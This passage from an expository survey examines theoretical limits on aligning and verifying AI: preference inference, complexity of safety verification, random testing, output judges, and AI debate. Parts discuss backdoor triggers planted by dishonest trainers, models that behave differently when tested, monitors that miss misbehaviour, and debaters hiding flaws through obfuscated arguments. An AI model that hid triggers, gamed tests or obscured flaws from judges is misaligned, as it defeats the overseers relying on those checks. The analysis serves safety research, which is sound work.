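The size limit K is another weakness. In Hirahara's hard cases, the perfect program computes a parity rule, and the difficulty is finding a program much shorter than the full list of features. A learner with room for slightly more than n bits could store the whole list and find it by Gaussian elimination. A large language model's weights take up far more memory than any question it receives, so these cases don't show that learning is hard for a model of that size. Kearns and Valiant's result has no such limit and could replace Hirahara's in the proof, but the proof would then need a cryptographic assumption, and Guerzhoy's objection would still apply.

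Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. A valid proof in either direction would have to define "human-like" precisely and allow for inductive bias. Networks designed for images, for instance, learn from photographs more easily than a general method would. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) uses another kind of bias. Trying programs in order of length takes exponential time, and ordinary neural network training can need too many examples to find rules like parity. The paper therefore has a pretrained language model propose programs, then tests each one on held-out data.

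### What current models show about the theorem

No AI system can refute the theorem by performing well, because the theorem concerns all sources of examples and situations of unlimited size. But good performance can be evidence against applying the theorem to people. Writing is human behaviour, and language models choose plausible next words far more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard and say that existing systems fail to meet it, which is clearly false for text.

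They could reply that performance will collapse as situations become more complex. No finite set of tests can rule this out, but the theorem gives no size at which it should happen. They also cite systems that seemed human-like until researchers tested them more carefully. Such failures are weak evidence for intractability, since any imperfect model would fail some tests. Success at difficult work, such as the AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, is also weak evidence that a model has learned human judgement, because a program can find a proof without thinking like a mathematician.

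In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that the existence of people is a problem for claims of intractability. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because evolution only had to produce some language users, not copy the behaviour of existing ones. Children are a closer comparison because they learn much of their community's morality from a limited number of examples, though they start with brains like those of the people they learn from. Their success suggests that moral judgement is learnable with the right inductive bias, but not that current training methods have it.

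### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

A model that could predict everything a person would do might still fail to identify what the person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that many combinations of goals and reasoning errors explain any behaviour equally well. This limit does not depend on computing power, so it would remain even if P = NP.

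A person can be described as a reward function, which scores what happens, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Suppose Ann always orders tea rather than coffee. She might like tea and choose well, or like coffee and choose badly.

| What Ann wants | How she chooses | What she orders | What would please her |
|---|---|---|---|
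| Tea | Picks the best option | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee | Picks the worst option | Tea | Coffee |
| Neither in particular | Picks tea automatically | Tea | Either |

The proof is that, for any reward function, some planner ignores it and still produces exactly the observed behaviour, so behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Watching Ann for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already applies to an observer who knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always chooses badly might also answer wrongly.

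An assistant's regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the assistant's policy earns. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its regret at least half of the maximum possible.

### Why simple explanations don't solve the problem

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of competing explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Here, each explanation pairs what a person wants with how they choose their actions. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts this way. In another, the person always does what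 they most want to do at that moment. In a third, they hate everything they do and always pick the worst option.

A reasonable account of a person has to separate their goals from their mistakes, which takes extra information. If the reasonable account needs 100 more bits than an absurd one, and each bit halves an explanation's initial probability, the reasonable account starts out about 10^30 times less probable. It also has an opposite of almost equal length, in which the person has the opposite goals and works against them.

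Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that this part of their argument isn't fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was right.

### Assumptions that would help

The observer needs an assumption about goals or planning that behaviour alone can't establish. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions "normative" and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

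Existing methods already make such assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF assumes that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. This rules out the possibility that Ann likes coffee but always orders tea. The formula works badly when mistakes are systematic. If annotators regularly fall for confident but wrong answers, the reward model will reward confidence as if they valued it.

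Another approach is to build known human biases into the machine's model of people, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure. Suppose a man buys a doughnut whenever he passes a certain shop, but often takes a long detour to avoid it. An observer who knows about this bias can infer that he would rather eat fewer doughnuts. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that a machine could use. A developer would still have to decide to trust those shared judgements.

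Developers could also learn a person's mistakes from tasks with known goals, such as games that the person is paid to win, and assume that the person makes the same mistakes elsewhere. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulations to test ways of learning people's planning errors. Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that even a slightly wrong assumption about how people plan can lead to very wrong conclusions about what they want.

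An AI system built to reproduce people's judgements can avoid the problem, because it doesn't need to separate their goals from their mistakes. It can predict that Ann will order tea without inferring why. But if a café has run out of tea and she asks the system to choose for her, it needs to infer whether she likes tea or orders it without liking it.

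## Proving that a system is aligned

After training a model, a developer still has to find out whether it behaves as intended. Tests cover only the inputs someone tried, but a target that forbids an action usually forbids it on every input. Several authors argue that nobody can prove that a capable AI system will never take a forbidden action, and some of them conclude that alignment is impossible.

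Their arguments are easiest to assess if the target itself causes no trouble. So suppose that everyone accepts the target, and that a fast program can tell whether any single output is acceptable. (Checking one output can also be hard, for instance when a principle concerns distant consequences.)

### Why "safe on every input" is a coNP question

Whether a system is safe on every input is a coNP question. A single input that produces a harmful response shows that the system is unsafe, and if the system runs in polynomial time, anyone can confirm this efficiently by running it on that input.

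In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) shows that the problem is also coNP-hard by translating the tautology problem into it. A tautology is a logical formula that is true whatever values its variables take, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. Given a formula with m variables, Yao constructs a system that reads m bits and uses them as the variables' values. The system acts safely if the formula is true for those values and unsafely otherwise, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology.

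For the formula "x or not y", the system reads two bits and does harm on one of the four inputs, when x is false and y is true. For "x or not y or (y and not x)", it is safe on all four.

The system in this proof is very simple. The difficulty affects every kind of system that is flexible enough to evaluate logical formulas, and it doesn't come from the system's intelligence or from vagueness in human values.

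### Neural networks

Many results about neural networks concern ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. These units can compute logical operations if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For example, a unit that computes the sum x + y − 1 outputs "x and y", and a unit that computes 1 − x outputs "not x".

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one list of linear conditions and leads to an output that meets another. A linear condition limits a weighted sum, as in "the score for turning left is higher than the score for turning right". If the output conditions describe a failure, proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete.

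The number of units matters more here than the number of possible inputs. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and checking linear conditions on it takes polynomial time. If k units could be either on or off, there are at most 2^k cases, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k. Twenty such units give about a million cases, and 300 give about 10^90, but solvers can often rule out huge numbers of cases at once. Katz and colleagues used their solver to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks for drones, which have 300 units each, while a large language model has millions.

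### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text collects information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position collects information from exactly one other position at a time. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a machine with exponential memory can solve. If "accepting" an input stands for doing something forbidden, this is the safety question of whether any input makes the system do it. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem exists, even if P = NP.

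The proof works because a small transformer can accept only very long inputs. For example, it can accept only texts whose entries are numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. At each separator between entries, it looks back at the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. With n-digit binary numbers, the text must contain 2^n entries. The transformer can also look back to the last entry with the same number, which lets it compare each row of 2^n entries with the row before. The rows can then record each step of the work of a computer with 2^n memory cells. If that computer counts as high as its memory allows before it stops, the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which for n = 9 is more than 10^154.

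No user could enter such a text, and real models have a context window, which limits how much they can read. If the window's length is polynomial in the model's size, any harmful input is a short counterexample and the problem is back in coNP. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode such large counters, since these may be easier to verify. They also note that practical tools have made substantial progress on simpler networks but still mostly can't verify transformers.

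### Programs without limits

No algorithm can decide whether every possible program is safe. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For safety, given any program Q that does nothing harmful itself, we can write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q stops, deletes a hospital's records. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs for ever, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

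*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts this for language models with fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, and relies on NP-hardness for them instead.

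Both kinds of theorem also concern a single method that must work for every system of some type, whereas a developer usually wants to verify one model. That model is either aligned or not, and there may be a proof that relies on particular features of its design, although nobody may know how to find it.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal combines several of these results into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. No verifier for a sufficiently general class of systems can be all three. Any two are possible, sometimes trivially. For example, a verifier that rejects every system is sound and tractable.

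For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows from Katz's theorem if P ≠ NP. Agarwal offers a second argument that is supposed to hold even if P = NP. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system reads a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

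A verifier that can read the system's code can look up the threshold, so the second argument applies only to testers who see just the outputs. Developers also have the model's weights, and if P = NP, a program with access to a ReLU network's weights could solve Katz's problem in polynomial time.

Many practical verifiers give up completeness, so they can fail to certify a safe network. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of each unit. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes x, another computes 1 − x, and the output is their sum. The output is always 1, but the method bounds the two units separately and gives the output a range of 0 to 2. If safe outputs are those no greater than 1.5, the method can't certify this network. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 and bounding each half separately gives an upper bound of 1.5 for both halves,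 which is enough to certify it. But if the range of every input is split in two, each additional input doubles the number of cases to check.

Agarwal used this method to try to prove that the output of a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units is at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. The method certified up to 49 per cent of the square, but returned no verdict for regions covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but a complete check would have been easy. Each unit divides the square along at most one line, and 32 lines cut it into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so a program could find its minimum by checking the corners of the pieces. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of points, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square.

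### Allowing a small error rate

Yao argues that verification remains coNP-complete even if developers accept a small, non-zero error rate. But the proof covers only error rates below the smallest that a faulty system could have. A system that reads m bits and fails on a single input has an error rate of 2^(−m). A verifier that tolerates less than this still has to distinguish one failure from none, which is the original problem.

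Yao says that a tolerance of one failure in a billion, as in aviation, falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but the range that the proof covers shrinks as the system's input grows. With 30 input bits, the proof already excludes that tolerance, because 2^(−30) is slightly less than one in a billion. With 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, it covers only tolerances below 10^(−301), which is far smaller than any error rate that a regulator might set.

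Checking whether a system's failure rate is within an exact limit remains hard even when the limit is much higher, because the answer can depend on a single input out of 2^m. But a developer who accepts a little leeway can use random tests. A few billion tests will very probably distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails on more than one in a billion inputs, however long the inputs are.

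Random tests also work against another of Yao's constructions, a system with a secret cryptographic trigger that supposedly takes exponential time to detect. The trigger in the proof fires on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would detect it with 99.9 per cent probability. A trigger that responded to only one secret password would be a much more serious problem.

### Whether safe systems are vanishingly rare

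Yao also claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible settings, just as a line takes up no area on a page. If so, random search would never find one, and Yao argues that training would almost surely miss them too.

In the proof, Yao considers a safe network and its safety margin, the distance between its inputs and the nearest point at which its decision changes. Because some small change to the weights reduces this margin, Yao infers that every safe network has unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it. The inference fails for any network whose margin is larger than the safety rule requires. If the rule requires a margin of 0.1 and the network has 0.3, a change that reduces the margin by 0.01 leaves the network safe. Or suppose a network has a single weight w, outputs w × x for x between 0 and 1, and is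 safe as long as the output never exceeds 1. Then every w up to 1 is safe, so a network with w = 0.5 stays safe under any small change to w.

A further theorem is meant to extend such results from perfect safety to any tolerated error rate. But it reverses a subset relation, treating the systems with an error rate of at most 1 per cent, for example, as a subset of those with an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent.

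Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a probability of harm below the chosen threshold of 1 per cent. If such policies had measure zero, random sampling would practically never find one. At this rate, it would take about 270 attempts on average. Even if safe policies were much rarer, training might still find them, because it doesn't choose weights at random. For example, training finds weights that let a network recognise cats, although hardly any random setting would.

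### From "not polynomial" to "exponential"

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) derives a similar trilemma from logic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. One of its theorems concerns an AI system in a fixed, finite environment, where checking a safety specification can be PSPACE-hard. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications cannot be checked in sub-exponential time.

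That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, such as n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for 2^n. Some PSPACE-complete problems are known to have sub-exponential algorithms. For example, if an algorithm solves a PSPACE-complete problem in about 2^n steps on inputs of length n, we can create a new problem by adding n^2 blank symbols to the end of each input. The new problem is still PSPACE-complete, but its inputs have a length N of about n^2, so the same algorithm takes only about 2^√N steps.

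The trilemma still holds despite this mistake, because its proof relies only on there being no polynomial-time verifier. Gumbau Mezquita also considers certifying a system for every possible finite hardware configuration, which is undecidable by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem applies only if there is no limit on the size of the configurations, since with a limit a program could in principle check them all.

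Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that rewrite themselves. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system will stay safe after its next rewrite, and Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. This doesn't follow, because an undecidable problem can have many easy cases. For example, a program might rewrite itself every day to choose its greetings differently, but be able to choose only from a list of 50 polite phrases. Its behaviour never settles down, yet it is easy to prove that it will always be polite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted rewrites avoids the theorem, but regards this as giving up some of the system's generality. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first (see the section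 on debate between AIs).

### What random testing can establish

Testing a system requires no proof about its internal workings. If the system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A developer who sees no failures in 3/p tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p. Reaching that confidence for a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests if none fail and about 4,700 if one does, while a rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests with no failures.

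These numbers don't depend on the length of the inputs or the complexity of the system. Three billion tests at one a second would take 95 years, but 10,000 copies of the system could finish them in three and a half days. Judging the results could be harder, since no team of people could read 3 billion answers, and an automatic judge that makes one mistake in a million would misjudge about 3,000 of them.

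Like the guarantees for learning from examples, the bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. This is a serious limitation in three situations.

Some failures are too rare and too harmful for the bound to be reassuring. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days. If each failure could kill thousands of people, the developer would need a much lower failure rate, and the number of tests required grows in inverse proportion to that rate.

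Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a poison only when a request contains a particular string of 20 characters. Random tests will almost certainly never include that string, but a user who finds it can post it online, and the failure rate on malicious requests then approaches 100 per cent. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no efficient tester could find from the model's outputs alone.

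Conditions can also change after the tests. Suppose a system mishandles 30 per cent of medical questions in Welsh, but only one test question in 100,000 is of this kind. The fault then adds only three in a million to the measured failure rate, yet a Welsh hospital using the system for such questions would see it mishandle 30 per cent of them. The system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that benchmark scores can overstate how safe a model is.

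*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes showing what a system can do from showing what nobody can make it do. For the second purpose, the 0.1 per cent of benchmark cases that a system failed are more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent. Testers can also search deliberately for failures, which imitates an attacker better, but a search that finds none gives no bound like 3/p.

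### The claim that alignment is not solvable

The pessimists are therefore right that random testing can't replace a proof when the worst input matters and that, if P ≠ NP, no fast verifier is both sound and complete for all networks. Großmann concludes more broadly that alignment is not solvable even with a fixed target, and the hardness of verification is only one of the reasons. Others are that training optimises imperfect substitutes for what people want, monitors miss some kinds of misbehaviour, and useful knowledge overlaps with dangerous knowledge. Rare failures also add up when people use a system millions of times, and they can spread if the system copies itself.

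Großmann acknowledges that the complexity results concern worst cases and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, but argues that worst-case theorems are appropriate because anyone who asks for a general guarantee is asking about the worst case. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion much narrower than "not solvable" suggests. The theorems rule out a general, efficient procedure for certifying alignment, but not a proof that a particular system is aligned. A system can also be aligned without anyone being able to prove it, just as a formula can be a tautology before anyone has checked.

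The point about rare failures doesn't depend on complexity theory, and for practical purposes it is the stronger argument. It would apply even if verification were easy, because a system that answers a billion questions a day would still fail about once a day at a verified failure rate of one in a billion. But how low the rate must be depends on the kind of failure. Großmann's examples of rapid spread suggest that for some failures it must be practically zero, whereas a daily mistake in a recipe would hardly matter.

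### Systems built to be checkable

Engineers usually build bridges from designs whose strength they know how to calculate, rather than building an arbitrary bridge and then trying to prove that it will stand. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose the same approach for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but point out that developers can start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

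A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts, so its alignment is at least decidable. If the input has L bits, a program can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output. This takes about a million runs for a 20-bit input but is infeasible for a page of text.

A more practical proposal has a second program, the judge, check each output before anyone sees it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer. The combined system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, however badly the original model behaves. This replaces a coNP question about every possible input, which would have to be settled in advance, with one quick check each time someone uses the system.

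The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, because if the judge approves a harmful answer without recognising the harm, the system approves it too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can pick out the harmful prompts, and that filtering outputs is intractable in some natural settings.

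Melo and colleagues note that agents can also undo the guarantee. An agent runs a model in a loop, feeding it the results of each action, and the loop may never end. A judge that approves each output separately may also miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as a thousand polite letters that overwhelm a small office. One way to end the loop is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. Another is a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems more reliable, because the penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop, and that depends on the agent maximising the reward its designers intended.

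A system that always stops eventually can still be impractical to verify. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of possibilities to around 2^80, whereas a million-bit memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Even 2^80 checks would take about 38 years on a million computers that each ran a billion checks a second, so a realistic design would need more structure than a time limit.

Another approach is to make the system prove that each action is safe before taking it. Finding a proof may take a long time, but a small, trusted program can check it quickly. However, the system can't take a safe action if it fails to find a short proof, and some safe actions may not have one. If NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe, then some tautologies have no proof of polynomial length, and neither does the safety of systems built from them.

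Existing certificates have similar gaps. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked guarantees for systems built around language models. One concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. It is sound everywhere, but it applies only when a certain inequality holds. In tests, the inequality held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries, which are the inputs an attacker might choose.

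Großmann raises a different objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Any proof would depend on the specification and the world model. For example, a proof that a robot never exerts more than a certain force on a patient gives little assurance if the model of the robot's arm leaves out wear in the joints. Engineers face the same problem with bridges and deal with it through safety margins and inspections, but they understand steel much better than anyone understands the open-ended settings in which people use language models.

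How much capability a developer has to give up depends on the property they want to guarantee. A simple filter can guarantee that a chatbot never prints a certain word, with almost no loss of capability. A developer can also guarantee that a medical system recommends only approved doses by making it choose from a table, but the system then can't help a patient whose case the table doesn't cover. To guarantee that a system never deceives anyone, a developer would first need a definition of deception that a program can check, and the easiest systems to certify under that definition might be the ones that say very little.

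## Checking answers through debate between AIs

Checking one answer is usually easier than verifying a whole system, but some answers are too long or technical for anyone to check. A lawyer might need days to read a 500-page contract that an AI wrote in a minute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about the answer in front of a judge. Both systems see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Once trained, a system can answer questions without debating.

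The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Only experiments can show whether this holds for real debaters and judges, but Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about ideal ones.

### How a second debater helps the judge

In the theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time program and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without help, the judge can decide only problems in P. With a written proof from one adviser, it can decide problems in NP, such as whether three colours are enough for a map. But if three colours are not enough, there may be no short proof of that.

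A second adviser can raise objections. If each adviser makes one statement, the judge can decide questions of the form "is there a proposal to which nobody has a good objection?" If they can make polynomially many statements, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, because any such problem can be translated into a game with polynomially many moves and a final position that a fast program can score. One adviser, Alice, says that the first player can force a win, and the other, Bob, denies it. They settle the matter by playing the game, in which whoever is right has a winning strategy.

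Suppose a hospital's emergency plan is adequate if, for each emergency, at least one planned response works whatever the complication. The judge can check whether one response works for one emergency with one complication, but each check takes a week.

| Emergency | Response | At night | In a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Evacuate the building | works | works |
| Fire | Seal off the ward | works | fails |
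| Flood | Move patients upstairs | works | fails |
| Flood | Drive patients to another hospital | works | works |

Alice says the plan is adequate. Bob picks an emergency, Alice picks a response, and Bob picks a complication. If Bob picks the flood, Alice chooses to evacuate the patients by road, which works whichever complication Bob picks. The judge checks that one case, and Alice wins.

Now suppose the road is impassable at night, so driving the patients away fails then and the plan is no longer adequate. Bob picks the flood again. If Alice picks moving patients upstairs, he names the power cut, and if she picks driving, he names night. The judge checks that one case and finds that the response fails, so Bob wins. A judge who checked a random case would probably have seen a success, because five of the eight cases still work. With 50 choices instead of three, there would be about 10^15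 cases, and the judge would still check only one.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to read. In one of its methods, Alice writes out the result of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If there are a billion gates, the judge reads about 30 bits to find the gate Bob chose and three more to check it. The paper proves that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

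### How much computing an honest debater needs

Irving and colleagues illustrate their theorem by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she claims 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that there are only 10 above 50, so he challenges that half, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits, she is claiming that a single composite number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that the splits add up and test whether that one number is prime.

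In theory the same method works for the primes below 10^100, with about 333 splits. But Bob has to know how many primes are in each half, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10^50 steps. An honest debater with realistic computing power could therefore lose to a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, carries out a task and writes down every step. The other, Bob, can find any mistake by repeating her work, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob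 objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to 75 per cent of them find the flaw.

Their guarantee depends on several conditions:

1. A person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, so it must have polynomial length.
2. The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge any step.
3. The judge can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another.
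4. If people's judgements vary, small changes in them have only a small effect on the result. When no judgement's probability shifts by more than 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points.

The need for a polynomial-length argument rules out counting the primes below 10^100, because nobody could write out all the steps.

The number of human judgements grows with K^2 but not with the length of the task. Even for K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million judgements of the disputed step to test whether Alice's stated probability is off by more than 1/600. An opinion poll with that margin of error needs about 350,000 people, so a tighter analysis could probably greatly reduce the number, though not to a handful. If people always gave the same verdict, a few judgements would be enough.

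### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater who could summarise steps instead of writing out every one could defend much longer arguments, but a summary can hide a flaw. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments.

Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice says that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob learns from a fast test that x is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor x, and no known method is fast enough. Alice may not know which claim is false either. If Bob guesses and Alice keeps dividing the range he picks, the chance that his range contains a factor becomes ten times smaller with each guess.

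Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find it:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

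Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large. She loses if she is wrong.

In the example, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. This implies that x is not prime and that each of Alice's claims has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can pick a range and say that 90 per cent is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten she is right and loses 0.9 the one time she is wrong, so on average she gains nothing unless she can locate the factor better than chance.

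More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some strategy gives Bob probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. Their construction requires the right answers, so in practice the strategy would have to be found through training. It also takes more computing power than Alice has, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims. For ten subclaims that is about a billion, so Alice has to divide each claim into very few parts.

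The new rules make it harder for Alice to win when she is right. Suppose she presents a correct proof with 100 steps, all necessary. Bob gives each step a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and says that no two errors occur together. The chances then add up to certainty that the proof fails. But each of Bob's estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him.

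The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The 100-step proof has ρ = 100. By contrast, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. Training also takes more debates when ρ is higher, because an argument with d levels needs on the order of ρ^d debates to give a useful signal. For d = 5, that is about 1,000 debates with ρ = 4 and 10 billion with ρ = 100.

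If an argument is unstable, Alice may lose even though she is right, but a false argument gains no advantage. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but no less safe, at least on average, since the theorem covers expected rewards and not the verdict in every debate. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong.

### Human judgement as a black box

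Nayebi objects that the classical theorems about checking proofs don't carry over to human judgement. The best known, by Adi Shamir, shows that a single adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem if the judge can ask random questions instead of just reading a proof. Shamir's method turns the computation into algebra, which requires a full description of the computation. Human judgement is a black box in this setting, because nobody has such a description of it and we can only consult people one question at a time.

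The objection is right about single advisers, but *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the theorem about debate still holds with a black box. Suppose the task is to ask people a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A single adviser could lie about one answer, and the judge would have to check them all to be sure of catching the lie. With a second debater, the judge only has to check the answer the two disagree about.

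Chen and colleagues would still rather avoid debate, because it requires two equally capable systems, at least one of which is honest. They show that one adviser is enough for some tasks, such as those whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If the task is to report whether most answers are "yes", and 60 per cent are, the adviser would have to lie about a tenth of all the answers to change the result. Checking 44 answers at random would catch at least one lie with 99 per cent probability.

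Nayebi's other objection, that debate needs a correct and unbiased judge, is more serious. Suppose the judge of the original hospital plan wrongly believes that ambulances can't run in a power cut. Bob can pick the flood and then the power cut, and win even though the plan is adequate. The judge is wrong about only one case in eight, but Bob can steer the debate to that case. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random disagreement between people, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it can tolerate a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

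### Experiments

Experiments before 2025 had mixed results. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a picture showed, in front of a judge program that saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but Zachary Kenton and colleagues found less benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a 2024 training experiment in which stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but stronger single advisers did not.

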